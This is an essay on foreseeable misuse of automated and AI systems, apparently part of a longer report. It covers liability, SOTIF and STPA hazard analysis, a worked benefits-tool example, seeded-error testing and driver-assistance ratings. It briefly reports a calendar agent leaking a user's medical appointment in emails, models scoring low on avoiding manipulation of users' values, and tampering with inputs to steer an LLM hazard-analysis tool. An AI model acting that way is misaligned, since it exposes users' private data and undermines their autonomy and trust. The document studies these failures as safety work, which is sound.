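### Should duty fall on the cheapest avoider?

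The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a general principle for dividing responsibility in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Applied to misuse, the argument runs as follows:

1. The law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them.
2. For each type of accident, one party can prevent it most cheaply.
3. A party will take worthwhile precautions if it has to bear the cost of failing to take them.
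4. The duty should therefore fall on the party that can prevent the accident most cheaply.

Some people will reject the first premise, because a claimant has a right to a benefit even if protecting that right costs more than the payment. The second premise is a problem even for people who care only about cost. Suppose an office decides 12,000 claims a year and 2% of the summaries omit something decisive. Each omission that caseworkers miss leads to a wrong decision, which costs €1,000. The firm could add a list of unused documents to each summary for €2,000 per office. The office could give caseworkers four more minutes per claim, which would cost €24,000 at €30 an hour. The rates below, at which caseworkers catch omissions, are invented.

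| Precaution | Omissions caught | Wrong decisions | Harm | Cost of precaution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 192 | €192,000 | €0 | €192,000 |
| List of unused documents | 40% | 144 | €144,000 | €2,000 | €146,000 |
| More time | 50% | 120 | €120,000 | €24,000 | €144,000 |
| Both | 80% | 48 | €48,000 | €26,000 | €74,000 |

The firm is the cheapest avoider. Acting alone, it would prevent each wrong decision for about €42, compared with about €333 for the office acting alone. But a duty on the firm alone would leave the total almost twice as high as if both acted, because caseworkers can use the list to see where to look and the extra time to look there. The principle works better if the law applies it to each precaution separately. The firm should then provide the list and the office the time.

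The third premise holds only if the responsible party knows what is going wrong. If the firm has usage data from a hundred offices, it can see that caseworkers in one of them decide claims unusually fast, while the manager there may think this pace is normal. The easiest useful step may be for the firm to tell the manager about the difference. The office could then hardly claim that it didn't know. The AI Act requires providers to warn deployers about systems that are dangerous or break the rules, but it doesn't clearly require this kind of feedback. If the office keeps its logs private, it should have to measure its pace itself.

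Any such calculation also depends on whose burdens it includes. Extra concentration and unpaid overtime don't appear in any budget, so telling caseworkers to be more careful will always look like the cheapest precaution.

### Blaming the nearest person

In an account published in 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the startled pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on their errors, although automation had left pilots with little practice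 at handling such situations.

The Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is a harder case. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, but also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. The company had earlier reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. Vasquez was at fault, but Uber was both developer and deployer and controlled nearly all the conditions that made inattention likely.

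The AI Act's oversight rules could protect people like the caseworkers or make them scapegoats. An overseer with enough time and the authority to stop the tool can prevent harm, but without that time and authority, the office has only chosen in advance whom to blame. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a warning that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is watching it.

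The opposite worry is that deployers will take less care if developers have most of the duties. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes a misconception among deployers that compliance is "the vendor's job". This is one adviser's impression, and it doesn't show that developers' duties caused the attitude. Deployers have little legal reason to relax under the Act, because the office must fulfil Article 26 however well the firm has complied with Article 9.

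A more plausible danger is that managers will trust the product's certification as uncritically as caseworkers trust its summaries. A certificate covers the use the developer described and assessed. It doesn't establish whether the staff have time to read the files, and the manager is responsible for finding out.

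## Predicting misuse before release

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse but doesn't explain how to find them. Car engineers already have a method for this, which ISO included in its 2019 specification on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) and kept in the full standard of 2022. Engineers use it to turn a general worry, such as "drivers may trust the car too much", into a specific chain of events that a designer can try to interrupt.

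### From a guide word to a scenario

Analysts first describe the intended function, including its known limits, who will use it and where. They then ask who could misuse it, since a passenger, not just the driver, could do so.

Next, they work through three stages of human action. A person has to recognise what is happening, judge what to do about it, and act. For each stage ISO supplies "guide words", short prompts for what might go wrong:

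| Stage | Guide word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Does not understand | The controls are too complicated |
| Recognition | False recognition | The driver misreads a crowded display |
| Judgement | Judgement error | The driver has a wrong impression of the system |
| Action | Slip or mistake | The driver is distracted or dozing |
| Action | Intentional | The driver breaks a traffic rule |
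| Action | Unable | The control is hard to operate |

Slips are errors rather than misuse, but collecting them here does no harm, because sorting the scenarios afterwards is easier than searching twice.

The analysts apply each guide word to the exchanges between driver and car, which are the driver's operation of the car, the car's warnings and the car's movement. They then add conditions such as weather, light and the shape of the road. In ISO's example, a car driving itself on a motorway loses track of the lane boundary, starts to drift and alerts the driver to take over. Applying "does not understand" to the alert produces a hazardous scenario in which the driver doesn't know what the alert means and does nothing, so the car leaves its lane.

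*Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (Patel, Jung and Cakir, 2024) fills in the same kind of table for a lane change on a motorway with missing lane markings, in clear daylight and light traffic. Its guide words, "false recognition" and "misjudgement", lead to a scenario in which the driver takes over late or steers too little. The scenario is specific enough to run in a driving simulator.

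The last step is to change the design and repeat the analysis. ISO's measures aimed specifically at misuse are better information, a better interface, and monitoring with warnings, none of which removes the opportunity for misuse. The specification describes a stronger measure elsewhere. Automatic parking is dangerous if a large object is sticking out of the open boot, so designers can disable the function until the boot is closed. That restriction is added to the function's description, and in the next round analysts might consider whether drivers will hold the latch down by hand to get around it.

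Nobody can examine every combination of conditions. Taking one condition from each of just five groups in ISO's list (weather, time of day, road shape, road surface and what the car is doing) gives 26,880 combinations, and applying the six guide words to each raises the total to 161,280. ISO tells analysts to select only the factors that influence hazardous events and lets them record the others as "not applicable". This keeps the work manageable, but an analyst who wrongly dismisses a factor will miss the scenarios that depend on it.

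### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO sorts all scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples here come from the benefits office at the time its tool went on sale.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: a caseworker refuses a claim without opening the file | Area 1: a caseworker uses the summary to find a payslip, then reads the payslip |
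| Unknown | Area 3: a manager searches the summaries for fraud suspects | Area 4: a trainer uses old summaries to teach new staff how files are organised |

The aim is to make the two hazardous areas acceptably small. A developer can move a scenario from Area 2 to Area 1 by improving the system or restricting its use. When someone discovers a scenario in Area 3, it moves to Area 2, so a good search makes the list of known hazards longer at first. A company that judges its safety team by the number of open hazards therefore gives the team a reason not to search for new ones.

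Analysts can check known scenarios one by one, but they need statistics for unknown ones. If a pilot of 1,000 independent cases produces no wrongful refusals, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3% (3 divided by the number of cases, at 95% confidence). An office that decides 12,000 claims a year could then wrongly refuse up to about 36 of them. This figure assumes that the pilot resembles normal use, which is doubtful because people tend to check less once they are used to a tool.

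The developer also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. ISO suggests, as one principle, that a new system should be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones, which allows a lower risk from one hazard to make up for a higher risk from another. But ISO adds that no particular scenario may be systematically unacceptable, however rare it is across all users. Suppose the benefits tool leaves a letter out of only 1% of files, but those are all the files with handwritten letters. Claimants whose doctors write by hand would then lose that evidence every time, even though the overall omission rate is low.

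### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Guide words focus analysts on the person at the controls. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start with the whole system and look for unsafe ways its people and machines can control one another, even when every part works.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, and the thrust reversers that slow the aircraft would not deploy. The pilots assumed that the reversers had deployed as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner, but this accelerated the aircraft forwards, and it hit an embankment. Increasing power would have been the right action if the reversers had deployed.

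STPA has four steps:

1. Analysts decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system (hazards) could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, and what feedback comes back.
3. They look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, called unsafe control actions.
4. They ask what could lead someone, or some piece of software, to give such a command.

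Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sorts unsafe control actions into four types. In the benefits office, they might look like this:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving a command causes a hazard | A caseworker doesn't ask for a missing medical report |
| Giving a command causes a hazard | A caseworker refuses a claim while the doctor's letter is unread |
| Too early, too late or out of order | A caseworker confirms the check before opening the file |
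| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The manager ends spot checks after one good month |

The last example concerns a manager who may never touch the tool. In the control structure, the manager sets the caseworkers' targets and gets feedback from the log, which records that every caseworker has confirmed every check. The manager therefore believes the staff are reading the files, and raises the daily target. The log is working, the caseworkers are meeting their target, and the manager is acting sensibly on that information. An analyst who asked only what a caseworker might do wrong at the screen could easily miss this problem.

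STPA also covers more kinds of harm. Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues point out in *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* that ISO 21448 deals only with physical injury, whereas a loss in STPA can be anything a stakeholder values. A wrongly refused benefit would not count as harm under the car standard's definition, so a developer of office software who uses the SOTIF method also needs STPA's wider definition of loss. STPA users can borrow from the SOTIF method in turn, because it makes analysts consider the conditions of use, which STPA has no systematic way to specify.

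Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, and cost much less. Leveson created the method, so these claims call for some caution. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, describe it as time-consuming, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) acknowledges that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find everything. STPA is still probably a better choice than older methods when the danger comes from targets, logs and reporting lines.

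### Drivers who expect the car to brake

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches in *Modeling and Validating Foreseeable Misuse in Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a study of drivers who rely on automatic emergency braking at high speeds, where designers deliberately limit the system. Designers can have good reasons for such a limit. One hazard ISO analyses is a car that brakes for no reason on a motorway and gets hit from behind.

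The researchers modelled the hazard with STPA, then estimated the risk numerically. By this estimate, the scenario narrowly met the acceptance criteria. After running detailed simulations and experiments with people in a driving simulator, they concluded that significant risks could remain even though the system behaved as its designers intended.

Narrowly meeting a safety limit can mislead a developer. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that drivers face an emergency at these speeds once in 100,000 hours, and that 1% of them wait for the car to brake and crash. That makes one crash per 10 million hours, just within a limit of 1.2. If 5% wait, there are five, about four times the limit. Only the assumption about human behaviour has changed. Such assumptions are often the least certain numbers in the calculation, so a developer should find out how far off each could be before the crash rate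 exceeds the limit.

The study covers only one scenario, so it can't show how often numerical analyses miss this kind of risk. It also leaves the designer with a dilemma, because harder braking at high speed would bring back the hazard the limit was meant to prevent. Kang and colleagues suggest further research on alerts that adapt to the situation.

### The benefits tool, worked through

The firm behind the benefits tool could carry out the SOTIF analysis in a few afternoons. It would first describe the tool's function, which is to help caseworkers find information in a long file. One known limit is that the tool has been tested in only one language. It also can't read some scans and sometimes leaves documents out, and caseworkers can't tell from the look of a summary that something is missing.

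Experienced caseworkers, new ones, team leaders and the manager could all misuse the tool. Claimants don't operate it, but they bear most of the harm. A caseworker handles forty files a day while the telephone rings, and some of the work takes place in claimants' homes. Letters also arrive after the tool has made its summary.

The firm can then take a guide word, such as "judgement error", and ask how it might apply to someone reading a summary. After a few weeks of good summaries, a caseworker could conclude that they are always complete. This belief does no damage on its own, but combined with a long queue and a scanned letter that the tool can't read, it leads to the hazardous scenario in which the caseworker refuses a valid claim. To prevent this, the firm could list the documents that the tool did not use and lock the "refuse" button until the caseworker has opened them.

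Doing the same with the other guide words gives a table like this one:

| Guide word | Misuse or error, and its cause | Condition of use | Harm | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not understand | A new caseworker thinks "no medical evidence" means that the file contains none | The tool could not read some pages | Refusal of a valid claim | Replace the phrase with "could not read pages 40 to 46" |
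| False recognition | A caseworker takes an old summary for a current one | A letter arrived yesterday | A decision on outdated evidence | Withdraw the summary when a new document arrives |
| Judgement error | A caseworker stops opening files because past summaries were good | Long queue, scanned letter | Refusal of a valid claim | List unused documents and lock refusals until someone opens them |
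| Slip | A caseworker with two claims open reads the wrong summary | A telephone call interrupts the work | A decision on another person's evidence | Show the summary and decision for only one claim at a time |
| Intentional | The manager searches all summaries for suspicious gaps | Pressure to find fraud | Investigation of honest claimants | Remove searches across claims |
| Intentional | A team leader lets staff refuse small claims on the summary alone | A backlog that never clears | Wrongful refusals, mostly of small claims | Require the file for every refusal and report exceptions to the head of the office |
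| Unable | A caseworker can't open the file on a phone | A home visit | A decision without the evidence | Show summaries on phones but accept no decisions there |
| Unable | A caseworker can't read a letter and relies on the tool to translate it | A language the firm never tested | A summary that reverses the letter's meaning | Detect the language and send the letter to a translator |

Some rows deserve more effort than others, and Patel and Jung recommend ranking misuses by severity and likelihood. The manager's search may occur in only a few offices, but each search could affect hundreds of people, so it should rank high. Reading the wrong summary probably happens more often, but the caseworker will usually notice an unfamiliar name. The firm should keep the low-ranked rows on file with its reasons for the ranking, since it may later learn that it misjudged how common those misuses are.

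The firm must then repeat the analysis on the changed design. If refusals stay locked until the caseworker has opened every unused document, busy caseworkers may open each one for only a second ("intentional"). If a document won't open because it is corrupt, the caseworker can't finish the case ("unable"), and the claimant has to wait. The firm could add a button that reports an unreadable document and asks the claimant for a new copy. The lock also makes approving a claim quicker than refusing it, which might lead tired caseworkers to approve doubtful claims. That may be acceptable in exchange for fewer wrongful refusals, but the office should know about it before it buys the tool.

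A real parallel is Avola, software that a Dutch city uses to apply the written rules on welfare and help caseworkers decide who is eligible. The city describes Avola in a public register of algorithms. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) mapped how the system and its oversight work, using interviews, surveys and workshops with eight people from the city administration, civil-society groups and the offices of municipal ombudsmen. A System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) based on these maps found hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including wrongful denial of benefits, deteriorating performance, and claimants' inability to contest wrong decisions.

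The table for the benefits tool omits the last of these hazards because every row ends when the office makes its decision. A claimant who isn't told that a refusal rests on an AI summary won't know to ask which documents the tool left out. The firm could fix this by printing the list of unused documents in the refusal letter. An ombudsman is more likely to think of this than an engineer, because ombudsmen meet people after the decision. But the Dutch study probably missed some of the shortcuts that caseworkers take at their desks, because it didn't consult the system's developers, and its municipal participants managed the product or worked on algorithm governance.

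### Other places to look for scenarios

Incident records show how people have already misused similar products. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examines how the technology, its makers and users, and society combined to cause harm in real incidents. It draws on the opening steps of STPA. Incident records over-represent harm that somebody noticed and could trace to an AI system. For example, a wrongful arrest may be reported in the newspapers, but there is no record of a claimant who is wrongly refused and gives up.

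Logs from a pilot can show less obvious habits, such as deciding a case two minutes after opening its summary, but they rarely show the reasons for them. To learn those, someone from the firm has to sit with the caseworkers for a few days. The manufacturer's representatives in *Micallef* could have learned what the press operators did, and why, by watching them work. People follow the rules more closely when a visitor is watching, so a late visit, after the novelty has worn off, is more useful than one in the first week.

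Language models can also suggest scenarios. Raeisdanaei and colleagues built open-source software that uses models to complete parts of an STPA, and they report high accuracy when testing it against analyses that engineers and researchers had made of real systems. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also proposes using language models to support the analysis of machine-learning systems. Agreement with existing analyses is good evidence that a model can take over routine work, but much weaker evidence that it will find what the engineers missed.

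These tools have hazards of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes one such tool and an STPA of it. The hazards include unlogged model calls, results from different model versions in one analysis, reports emailed with unresolved errors, and system descriptions tampered with to steer the results. A safety team that accepts a model's list of misuses without checking it is also overrelying on AI. It would do better to write its own list first, then ask the model about particular cells of the table, and show any new suggestions to a caseworker.

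### STPA for AI agents

Recent work applies these methods to products built on language models. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list and change events and send emails. In the paper's example, a user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting, and agrees to move the meeting. The agent then emails the user's colleagues and mentions the appointment. The user agreed only to the new time and had no reason to expect that the email would mention the treatment, so this isn't overreliance.

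The researchers list the people affected and what each values, then turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The colleagues value prompt news, so another is a late notice. The researchers derive two rules from these losses: an email must not contain anything private to people other than its recipient, and an email to each attendee must immediately follow every change to an event.

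Software outside the model would enforce the rules by checking each action before it happens. It would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones without asking, and request confirmation only when an action is ambiguous or the stakes are high. This could avoid much of the routine approval that makes permission prompts ineffective. In a formal model of the system, an automatic search quickly found leaks without the rules but none, within the limits of the search, once they were in place. The agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people under the rules.

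The guarantee holds only if the data is labeled correctly. If a calendar program marks a medical appointment as public, the rule won't protect it. The researchers have so far checked the idea in a formal model and plan to build software to enforce it.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) sets out a safety argument for language models that turn a driver's words into commands for the car, and tests it on two ways these models fail. The paper focuses on the model's failures, so a manufacturer would still need to analyze separately what drivers will ask the model to do.

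### What a complete list could mean

One objection is that these methods suit a car or a case-file summariser but not a general-purpose model. Such a model has no settled function to describe in the opening step, and almost anyone may use it under almost any conditions. Even a table with eight thousand rows would cover only a tiny part of that range. Doshi and colleagues partly agree. They chose a single-task agent because the wide scope of general-purpose agents makes precise safety requirements hard to write.

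The objection is right if completeness means listing every possible misuse, but no list for a car is complete in that sense either. A more modest standard is that the developer has asked every question the method requires. In a guide-word table, each cell would contain a scenario or a reason why there is none. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. This standard is useful to a regulator or a court because an outsider can check whether a developer has met it. But a developer can also meet it by filling every cell with something trivial.

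For an agent, the developer can list what the system is able to do instead of what people might want from it. If an agent has 12 tools, and so 12 kinds of action, checking each against STPA's four types of unsafe control action gives 48 questions to answer. A rule that the agent never sends private data to a stranger applies even when nobody predicted the reason for sending it. This approach works less well for a chatbot that only produces text, because its one kind of action is to answer. Its developer has to group misuses that share a remedy instead. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) recommended separate supplementary guidance for general-purpose AI, partly because such systems can develop unexpected capabilities and serve many sectors at once.

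Developers can also estimate how likely the next case of misuse is to be of a kind they haven't seen. A rule devised by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good puts this chance at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases so far. If reviewers find 200 cases in a pilot and six kinds have appeared only once, about 3% of further cases will be of a new kind, and the developers can reasonably move on. If 40 kinds have appeared only once, the figure is 20% and the search is far from complete. The estimate doesn't account for severity, however, so the kinds still undiscovered may include the most harmful one.

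Any such result also goes out of date. In 2022 ISO added a clause on what developers should do once a function is in use. The firm would have to review its table again when the laboratory replaces the underlying model, the office starts feeding summaries into another program, or caseworkers find a quick way around the lock.

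## Testing whether a design withstands misuse

The hazard analysis of the benefits tool led to a list of design changes, including locking the "refuse" button until the caseworker has opened every document the summary left out. Testing the model won't show the firm whether the lock works, because the model writes the same summaries whether or not anyone opens those documents. If 2% of summaries omit a decisive document, none, some or all of those omissions could lead to wrongful refusals, depending on what caseworkers do.

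*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and were asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than those who used whatever they normally would at home. Newer models have overtaken the ones in the trial, and most of these failures weren't overreliance, but testing the models alone would not have revealed them.

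A useful test needs the whole system and people who do the job, working with their usual number of files and interruptions. It also has to last for weeks, because people check a tool's output less once they have come to trust it.

### A seeded-error test from start to finish

In a seeded-error test, testers plant known errors in a system's output and count how many the operators catch. Airport security has long used this method, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was a seeded-error test with one planted error per person.

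For the benefits tool, the firm would start by planting omissions and misreadings from its pilot, in roughly the proportions the tool makes them. If it plants only glaring errors, the office will look more careful than it is. A competent caseworker must be able to find each error by reading the file. The errors should also be rare, because an error in every second file would soon put everyone on guard. Planting one in every fifty files would match the tool's own error rate of 2%. To protect claimants, the firm can use altered copies of closed cases and intercept the decisions before any letter goes out.

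Caseworkers should know that test files will appear in the next few months, but not which files they are. Whoever judges the decisions should not know which version of the screen the caseworker had. For comparison, some caseworkers should get the same files without a summary. An error counts as caught only if the caseworker reports it or the decision takes account of the missing document, so opening the file isn't enough.

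The number of errors depends on how precise the answer must be. For a catch rate *c* measured on *n* independent errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(*c* × (1 − *c*) ÷ *n*)

If the firm expects a catch rate of about 80% and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points, it needs 246 errors. With one error in every fifty files, that means 12,300 files, or about three weeks' work for 20 caseworkers who each handle forty a day.

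The errors aren't independent, though, because a careful caseworker catches most of them and a hurried one misses most. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 246 errors are equivalent to only about 116 independent ones, and the margin widens to 7 points. Giving the same 20 people more errors would help very little, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than 200 independent ones. The firm would do better to recruit about 43 caseworkers and give each 12 errors.

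The firm should set the pass mark before it sees any results, and base it on how much harm is tolerable. If the tool omits something decisive from 2% of files and the office will accept uncaught omissions in at most 0.5%, caseworkers must catch at least 75% of the omissions. The design should pass only if the whole margin of error lies above 75%. With the equivalent of 246 independent errors, an observed rate of 82% would pass, because the true rate is probably at least 77%, but 78% would fail, because the true rate could be as low as 73%. The firm should also set a limit on how many correct summaries caseworkers overrule.

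Staff may feel that the test is a trap, which is a reasonable concern if their managers see individual scores. The firm can report results only for the office as a whole, which is enough to judge the design.

A seeded-error test measures overreliance but not out-of-scope use. To test for the latter, the firm could give several managers a realistic assignment, such as reducing fraud by the end of the quarter, and watch what they try to do with the tool.

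### What a clean result proves

Suppose 60 of the planted summaries describe the wrong claimant, and caseworkers catch every one. Their true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. This figure comes from the "rule of three", which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* when *n* independent trials produce no failures. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

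To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the firm would need about 300 trials without a miss. One miss in 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%. The firm might then adjust the screen and start counting again, which is legitimate if it really changed the design and also reports the earlier result. If it repeats the test on the same design until one round has no misses, the bound no longer holds.

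The rule is an approximation for large *n* and exaggerates the uncertainty after a few trials. After three successes in three attempts, it gives an upper bound of 100% on the failure rate, while the exact calculation gives 63%. Three successes are still very weak evidence about human behaviour, but they may be better evidence about software, which often responds to the same input in the same way.

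### Fifty takeovers in a driving simulator

Patel and Jung ran a simulator study to find a way to measure how well safeguards prevent misuse. The simulated car lost the lane markings during a lane change, warned the driver, and about two seconds later asked the driver to take over. The study used a limit of 1.77 seconds for a prompt takeover. The car left its lane in 28 of 50 runs (56%).

Patel and Jung then calculated how likely drivers were to misjudge the steering after prompt and late takeovers, and concluded that misjudgement was much less likely after late ones. But their formulas for these conditional probabilities are inverted. Of the 10 prompt takeovers that ended in a departure, 6 involved misjudgement, so the probability of misjudgement among them was 0.6. Patel and Jung instead divided 10 by 6 and got 1.67, which cannot be a probability because it exceeds 1. They interpreted the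 figure as meaning that drivers were 1.67 times more likely to misjudge the situation.

Turning the fractions the right way up does not solve the problem, because the figure for late takeovers would then be 8 ÷ 2, or 4. The published counts therefore can't be totals and parts of those totals, as the formulas require. They do add up to 28, the number of departures, which suggests that they are five separate groups:

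| Takeover in runs that ended in a departure | Misjudgement | False recognition | Neither recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 6 | – | 10 | 16 |
| Late | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

On this reading, drivers misjudged the steering in 6 of the 16 prompt takeovers that ended in a departure (38%) and 8 of the 12 late ones (67%), which reverses the paper's conclusion. Patel and Jung did not report this result, which is a recalculation that depends on an assumption about the table.

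The recalculated difference is weak evidence too. Even if the runs were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Patel and Jung do not state how many drivers took part, so the same few people may have produced many of the runs. The figures also cover only departures, and without counts of the prompt and late takeovers that ended safely, nobody can tell how much a late takeover raises the risk. In one of the five runs the paper describes in detail, the car left its lane a quarter of a second before the driver took over, so the driver's steering can't have caused that departure.

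Patel and Jung also did not compare runs of the scenario with and without a safeguard, which is the comparison a developer most needs. They define a score for how accurately a system detects and mitigates misuse, but report no value for it. In an earlier paper on the same scenario, Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they had not evaluated their warning display and that drivers in a fixed simulator can't feel the car move. The method would still be useful if researchers randomly assigned enough drivers to two versions of the warning and counted departures in each group.

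### Independent ratings of driver assistance

Car buyers can't run such experiments, but two organisations publish ratings of the safeguards in Level 2 systems. One is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. In IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), a test driver misuses the system in scripted ways. The driver covers the monitoring camera, drapes a cloth over their face, looks down, or holds a foam block the size of a phone. In one test, an ankle weight hangs on the steering wheel to imitate a hand.

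The top rating on attention reminders requires the car to give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds it must add a third kind or start an emergency slowdown. The top rating for emergency procedures requires the car to slow down, call for help and lock the driver out of the system for the rest of the drive. IIHS performs most tests three times and counts the worst result. It then adds up demerits, with the heaviest penalty for systems that work while the seat belt is undone or automatic emergency braking is off.

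In the first round, in March 2024, IIHS rated one of the 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The table shows five of them, with category ratings from IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*. The demerits are calculated from IIHS's weights for all seven categories, including three that the table omits.

| System | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Safety features | Demerits | Overall |
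|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good | 21 | Acceptable |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Acceptable | 45 | Marginal |
| GM Super Cruise | Poor | Good | Good | Good | 46 | Marginal |
| Ford BlueCruise | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor | 73 | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor | 130 | Poor |

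The overall rating hides how systems did in individual categories. Ford's system monitored drivers better than the Lexus did, and would have been rated acceptable overall if it had earned a good rating for safety features. The Tesla results are also out of date, since Automotive Fleet reports that IIHS tested software from before the December 2023 recall. In PropertyCasualty360's *Most partial automation driving systems lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey argues that fixes are readily available because at least one system did well in each category. That slightly overstates the results for driver monitoring, where no system earned better than "acceptable".

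These tests show whether a car responds to misuse, but not whether real drivers misuse it less. They take place on straight roads in daylight and good weather. None of the seven categories covers whether a system can be engaged on unsuitable roads, so a car could earn the top rating even if its system works on a road like Card Sound Road.

The *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, awards up to 100 points for the assistance a system gives and up to 100 for keeping the driver engaged. Only the lower of the two scores counts. A car with 90 points for assistance and 60 for engagement therefore gets 60, and better steering would not raise that score until its maker improved engagement. The rule penalises the problem NHTSA criticised in Autopilot, that its controls were too weak for its capabilities. Euro NCAP then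 adds up to 100 points for what the car does when a sensor fails, the driver falls asleep or a collision is imminent. The highest grade, "Very Good", requires 160 of the 200 points.

The engagement score covers some causes of misuse as well as the response to it. A system with a word like "assist" in its name earns 10 points, while one with "auto" or "pilot" earns none. Cars that detect hands only by force on the steering wheel get no points for hands-on monitoring. Systems earn a small bonus for locking drivers out for the rest of the journey after three distractions within half an hour.

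In June 2025, Euro NCAP graded nine cars under an earlier protocol. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, it rated the Kia EV3, Porsche Macan, Renault 5 and Toyota bZ4X Very Good, the Mazda CX-80 and Xpeng G9 Good, and the Tesla Model S, Volvo EX30 and MG ZS Moderate. Carscoops reports that the Model S scored only 30% for the balance of assistance and engagement.

A high grade doesn't guarantee good monitoring. The Kia's datasheet from Euro NCAP (2025) gives it 5 of 20 points for driver monitoring, which it offset with nearly full marks for its name, manuals, displays and steering. Under the 2026 rules, a car with 5 of 25 points for monitoring could still reach 80 for engagement, and so earn the top grade if it also scored 80 for both assistance and safety backup. But it would lose the driver-monitoring points in its separate star rating, for which the new rules require at least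 half marks.

Manufacturers also learn to pass any test that never changes. In Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four pronged shake*, Euro NCAP concedes that everyone knows the formula for five stars and says it will vary its driver-assistance scenarios from 2026. The developer of the benefits tool should likewise replace its planted errors regularly, or it may build a screen that catches only those errors.

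### Simulated users and what they miss

AI laboratories release new models so often that a trial with people may be out of date before it ends. Researchers have therefore built evaluations in which one language model simulates the user and another is tested.

In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), Sturgeon and colleagues used language models to write users' requests and grade the replies. They scored assistants on six behaviours, including correcting misinformation, asking for missing details and leaving important decisions to the user. Support for users' agency was low to moderate overall, and more capable models did not consistently do better. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding manipulation of users' values, a weakness that a single overall score would have hidden.

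Some causes of overreliance appear only in longer conversations. People may trust a system too much if it seems human. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues had simulated users hold conversations of several turns with models, and counted humanlike behaviours such as expressing empathy. Most of the behaviours first appeared after more than one turn, so single-question tests would have missed them. A further study with 1,101 people confirmed that these behaviours predicted how humanlike real users found a model, but it did not show that users accepted more wrong answers.

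Without such a check, results from simulated users can be badly misleading. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients in their medical trial, but these did not predict the human participants' failures. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study of AI agents for customer service, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

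A simulated caseworker has no queue and never gets bored. If the developer instructs it to be careless, it will be careless in whatever way the instruction suggests, which reveals little about real caseworkers. Simulation is more useful for testing how the assistant behaves. The developer could have the simulated caseworker ask a thousand leading questions suggesting that eligible claimants don't qualify. If the current model wrongly agrees 5% of the time and its replacement 12%, the developer has good reason to delay the update. It would still need real caseworkers to find out how many claimants the difference would harm.

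### Monitoring after release

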